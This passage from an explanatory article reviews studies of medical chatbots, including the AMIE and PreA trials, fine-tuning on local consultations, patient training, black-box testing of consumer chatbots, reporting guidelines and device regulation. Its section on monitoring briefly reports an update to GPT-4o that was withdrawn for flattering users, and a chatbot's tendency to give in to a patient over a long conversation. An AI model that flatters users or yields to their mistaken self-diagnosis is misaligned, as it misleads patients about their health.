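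The doctors completed a questionnaire after 60 of the 98 visits. They had read AMIE's material beforehand in 44 of those cases. They found it helpful in 33 cases and thought it might have changed what they did in 25. One doctor rated it somewhat harmful, out of concern that a mention of lymphoma had made the patient anxious, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*.

Halfway through the study, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine output from both models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

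### PreA, a randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, with a control group, of PreA, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Many patients in China go to a hospital specialist without a referral. PreA interviews them in the waiting room by voice or text and writes a report for the specialist. It uses simpler language for people who read poorly.

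Between February and April 2025, the team randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Carers took part for children and for adults without a phone. The trial excluded people with psychological disorders and those the team considered unsuitable for a conversation with a chatbot. The analysis covers 2,069 people and 111 specialists. The team froze PreA before enrolling anyone, so everyone who used it had the same version.

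These are the three main outcomes:

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the specialist consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of the report's value, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Patients who had help from staff did about as well as those who used PreA alone, which suggests that most participants could use it without help.

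The time saving is reliable because it was measured from platform and hospital records, but only doctors saved time. Consultations were 1.3 minutes shorter with PreA. Specialists spent 0.25 minutes reading a PreA report, compared with 0.07 minutes for the control report, so they saved about 1.1 minutes per patient overall. Patients spent 3.5 minutes using PreA, more than it saved them. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, calls this partly a transfer of effort to patients. He adds that a shorter consultation is not obviously better when it would otherwise last only four minutes.

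The ratings are weaker evidence. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could tell too, because the control report gave only the patient's age and sex. Basu observes that almost any structured report would seem more useful than that.

The main and secondary outcomes did not include whether diagnoses were correct or whether patients were harmed. Tao and colleagues later compared a sample of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and outright disagreement was rare, but the specialist's notes were missing in roughly a quarter of cases. The specialists had read PreA's suggestions before writing their notes, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm PreA's diagnoses.

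The team looked for signs of undue influence by training a program to distinguish PreA patients' notes from control patients' notes. The program did little better than chance. Basu considers this weaker evidence than a direct record of when doctors accepted, changed or rejected PreA's suggestions.

The most interesting result for patient language is that consultations were shorter at every level of education, including among the 15% of participants with no more than primary schooling. But a consultation can be short even when the specialist has an incorrect report. Testing whether PreA understood less educated patients as well as others would require comparing its reports with what those patients meant.

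Tencent's WeChat AI supplied computing resources and technical support for PreA, and discussions about commercial licences are under way, according to Basu.

### A version tuned on local conversations

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues tested whether training on real consultations would help close the gap between curated text and patient language. They fine-tuned PreA on transcripts of 515 consultations they had recorded in rural clinics and urban health centres across 11 provinces. They then compared the tuned version with the original, which they had refined through prompts and feedback from patients, carers and health workers. Both versions interviewed 300 virtual patients, and experts scored the resulting reports out of 5 without knowing which version had written them.

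| Part of the report | Original PreA | Tuned on local conversations |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

According to the experts, the tuned version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. It also left out basic details such as age and sex, and its tone was unfriendly. The recordings included hurried doctors as well as patients, and the model seems to have learned the doctors' habits.

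Some of those habits make sense in person. A doctor who can see the patient doesn't need to ask her age, and the transcripts contained implicit references to physical examinations, which a chatbot can't perform. A text-only system trained to copy the doctor's side of these conversations learns to skip questions it needs to ask.

The comparison is still a poor test of whether real conversations help a model understand patients. It used simulated patients, and no real patient in the trial used the tuned version. The team had also refined the original version on 300 other profiles from the same batch, which gave it an advantage. Tao and colleagues also say that fine-tuning overrode the prompts when the two conflicted, so the tuned version had lost some of the guidance that made the original good. A fairer experiment would keep the patients' words from the recordings, have good clinicians write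 new replies, and train the model on the resulting conversations.

### Teaching patients to talk to a chatbot

A related group tried teaching patients how to talk to a chatbot. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people in 11 Chinese provinces to use a chatbot called P&P Care with or without first watching short video lessons on matters such as how to start and end a conversation. The analysis included 2,113 people, 59% of them from rural areas.

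The main outcome was how well people showed in the conversation that they understood their own health needs. The group with lessons averaged 2.95, and the group without averaged 2.34. The group with lessons also had longer conversations (1,496 Chinese words versus 1,222). People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people, and rural participants gained less than urban ones.

So patients can learn to communicate better with a chatbot, at least right after a lesson. Part of the measured gain may come from longer conversations, which give a person more chances to show understanding. The trial didn't test whether the chatbot then gave better advice. Its safety results are also hard to believe. Li and colleagues report that P&P Care made no unsafe or invented statements in conversations totalling 21,202 turns, so the checks may have been lenient. Their affiliations, like those of the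 PreA team, include Tencent's WeChat AI.

Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether P&P Care is better than seeing a doctor or doing nothing. Li and colleagues ruled out a usual-care group because there were too few primary care doctors and those doctors were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

### Monitoring after release

The most serious errors, missed emergencies, are also the hardest to find in ordinary use. In the earlier example, the model labels about 8,900 messages as routine, of which either 5 or 15 are emergencies. A nurse who rechecked 500 of the routine messages at random would expect to find 0.3 emergencies in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so she couldn't tell the safer performance from the more dangerous one. Reviewing only the alarms wouldn't help either, since a missed emergency raises no alarm. A clinic would do better to link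 messages to hospital admissions over the following days, then review how the admitted patients had described their symptoms.

A company that sells a chatbot to the public usually can't make that link. Outsiders can't even see the messages, so they can only test the product from outside. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Testing the Black Box* to find out whether the health advice consumer chatbots give varies with a person's location, browsing habits, beliefs and social circumstances.

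They ran into several obstacles when testing the consumer products. Simple factual questions produced stable answers, which could hide a tendency to give in to a user over a long conversation. They couldn't tell whether a reply depended on location, cookies, earlier chats or subscription type, and they couldn't always reset a session to a clean state. Terms of service, rate limits and bot-blocking software prevented large-scale testing. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using an API, as the Oxford team did, but the consumer product may have memory and safety filters that the API lacks.

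Gorijavolu and colleagues report no measured differences in advice, so their paper is evidence that such a test is difficult, not that chatbots treat people unequally.

Companies can undermine even a well-designed test by changing the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without notice. The product may show no version number that a researcher could cite. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. A chatbot with that fault might be more likely to agree with a patient who has already decided that she pulled a muscle.

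An update to the product can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. If a team tests vignettes in March and patient messages in April, and the product changes in between, the difference in results will include any effect of that change. The team can guard against this by sending both versions of each case on the same day, in random order. Repeating a small fixed set of cases every day would help show when the product has changed, though not why.

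Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to publish version numbers and meaningful notes on changes, to disclose which information about a user can affect health advice, and to let researchers test at scale under agreed safeguards. Publishing version numbers and notes would take companies little effort and would be the most helpful of these steps for anyone trying to repeat a study.

### Reporting guidelines

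Three guidelines list what researchers should disclose. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies of AI decision support in live care. Researchers following it should report who the users were, how they and the AI worked together, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone modified the system during the study. The guideline is meant to bring out details such as AMIE's change of model.

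TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is for studies of language models in healthcare more generally. It includes items on the model's version, the data, the prompts, how people judged the output, and the degree of human oversight. Brodeur and colleagues followed this guideline. CHART, also from 2025, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it report the exact model, the wording and date of every query, whether each query began a new chat, and how they defined a good answer.

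These details are especially important in studies of patient language, because a single word of the prompt can change the result. But the guidelines set standards for reporting rather than for study quality, so a team could disclose everything on the list and still have tested only tidy messages from young, fluent writers.

### Device rules in the United States and the EU

Both systems depend heavily on what a product's maker says it is for. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A chatbot presented as a source of general information may therefore fall outside the rules, even if people use it to decide whether to call an ambulance. Some software that supports medical decisions is exempt, but only if its users are health professionals.

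Makers of higher-risk devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. Many get it by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which doesn't always require a clinical trial. A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates in advance, which is more orderly than making unannounced changes. After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that the FDA can also order a maker to collect safety data on certain devices.

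Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body. The maker has to supply clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after release. The regulation also requires devices for lay people to work properly despite reasonably expected variation in how those people use them. Such variation arguably includes typos, dialect and missing details, so a maker that tested only on vignettes would have trouble showing that it met this requirement. These rules don't apply to a general chatbot that its maker doesn't present as a medical product.

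Gorijavolu and colleagues argue that chatbots giving health guidance to patients should face similar monitoring. They call device regulation an imperfect analogy, which seems right because a general chatbot has no single intended use to judge it against.

### The case against waiting for trials

Critics object that this staged approach is too slow when millions of people already ask chatbots about their health. PreA's last participants enrolled in April 2025, and the results appeared in January 2026. The AMIE study ended in November 2025 and appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and Basu warns that the same system could behave better or worse on a newer model.

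A trial with short-term outcomes needn't take years. PreA recruited more than 2,000 people in 12 weeks, and much of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication. A trial could also test a service instead of a single model, and require each new model to pass a retrospective test and a period of silent running first. Some findings will also stay relevant for longer, because people will probably go on skimming replies and forgetting to mention their operations whichever model answers them.

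Another objection is that trials unfairly compare chatbots with doctors even when the user could not have reached a doctor. Many people who ask a chatbot about chest pain at midnight would otherwise have searched the web, asked a relative or gone to bed.

The control group should be chosen carefully because it can reverse the verdict on a model, even when the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model recognises 85 of 100 emergencies and everyone follows its advice. In a town where only 60 of those 100 people would otherwise have sought care in time, the model gets 25 more of them to hospital. At a clinic whose nurses already catch 97, replacing the nurses with the model would mean missing 12 more emergencies.

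The comparison is still needed, because nobody knows the figure of 60 without measuring it. People who are frightened enough may go to hospital without any advice, and some of them would stay at home if a chatbot reassured them. Where doctors are scarce, a trial can compare the chatbot with whatever people there do now, even if that is nothing, and follow both groups long enough to count the emergencies missed in each.
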